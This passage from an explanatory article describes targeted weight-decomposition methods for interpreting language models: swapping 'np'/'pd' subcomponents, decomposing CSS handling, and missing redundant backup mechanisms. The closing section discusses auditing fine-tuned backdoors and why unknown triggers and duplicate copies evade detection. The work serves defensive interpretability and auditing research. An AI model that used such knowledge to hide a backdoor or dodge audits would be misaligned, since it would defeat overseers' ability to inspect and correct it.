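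On the 12-layer model, the method found 248 subcomponents. Removing the ones specific to "np" or "pd" erased that completion while changing predictions on other text by less than 0.01 nats. Vigouroux and Sharkey also swapped the output directions of two pairs of subcomponents. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions on most other text barely changed. They had not trained the decomposition to make this swap possible, so the result is good evidence that the decomposition found the weights the model uses.

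In the two-number example, general text that used the second input would force the arbitrary 3 to 0. This remedy doesn't work for a trigger nobody knows about, because no such text is available. If an auditor knows the trigger, one prompt may be enough to find the weights involved, whereas a sparse autoencoder would need many varied examples.

Targeting a single prompt gives a coarse decomposition, because subcomponents that are always used together can merge into one. For the two import prompts on the four-layer model, the targeted method found 77 subcomponents, while VPD's decomposition of the whole model uses 1,708 on the same prompts. Vigouroux and Sharkey also decomposed something broader, the four-layer model's handling of CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7% of the compute that VPD needed for the whole model. The resulting 1,638 subcomponents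 predicted CSS roughly as the original model did, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, and failed on every other language tested.

### Backup copies and changes in the weights

A decomposition can also miss a mechanism that is in constant use if the network has two ways of doing the same thing. Either one preserves the output, so the pressure to use few subcomponents favours leaving one out. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy network to copy a number, randomly switching off each of its two attention layers during training so that both learned the task. The decomposition missed many of the attention subcomponents and left their computation in $\Delta$. They also found preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS decomposition, but none in the import-prompt decomposition. A developer who used such a decomposition to delete a dangerous ability might delete only one copy of it.

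Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. For a backdoor added by fine-tuning, this would have the same advantage as Kumar's dictionary of activation differences, and it would also need a copy of the earlier model. Unlike that dictionary, the weight difference would contain the backdoor's weights even if the trigger never appeared in the auditor's text. But ordinary fine-tuning changes many other things, so the auditor would still have to separate $W_2$ from the rest, though on a smaller scale. Even a perfect separation would give only the direction in the activations that the backdoor reads, and the auditor would then have to find a text that produces it.
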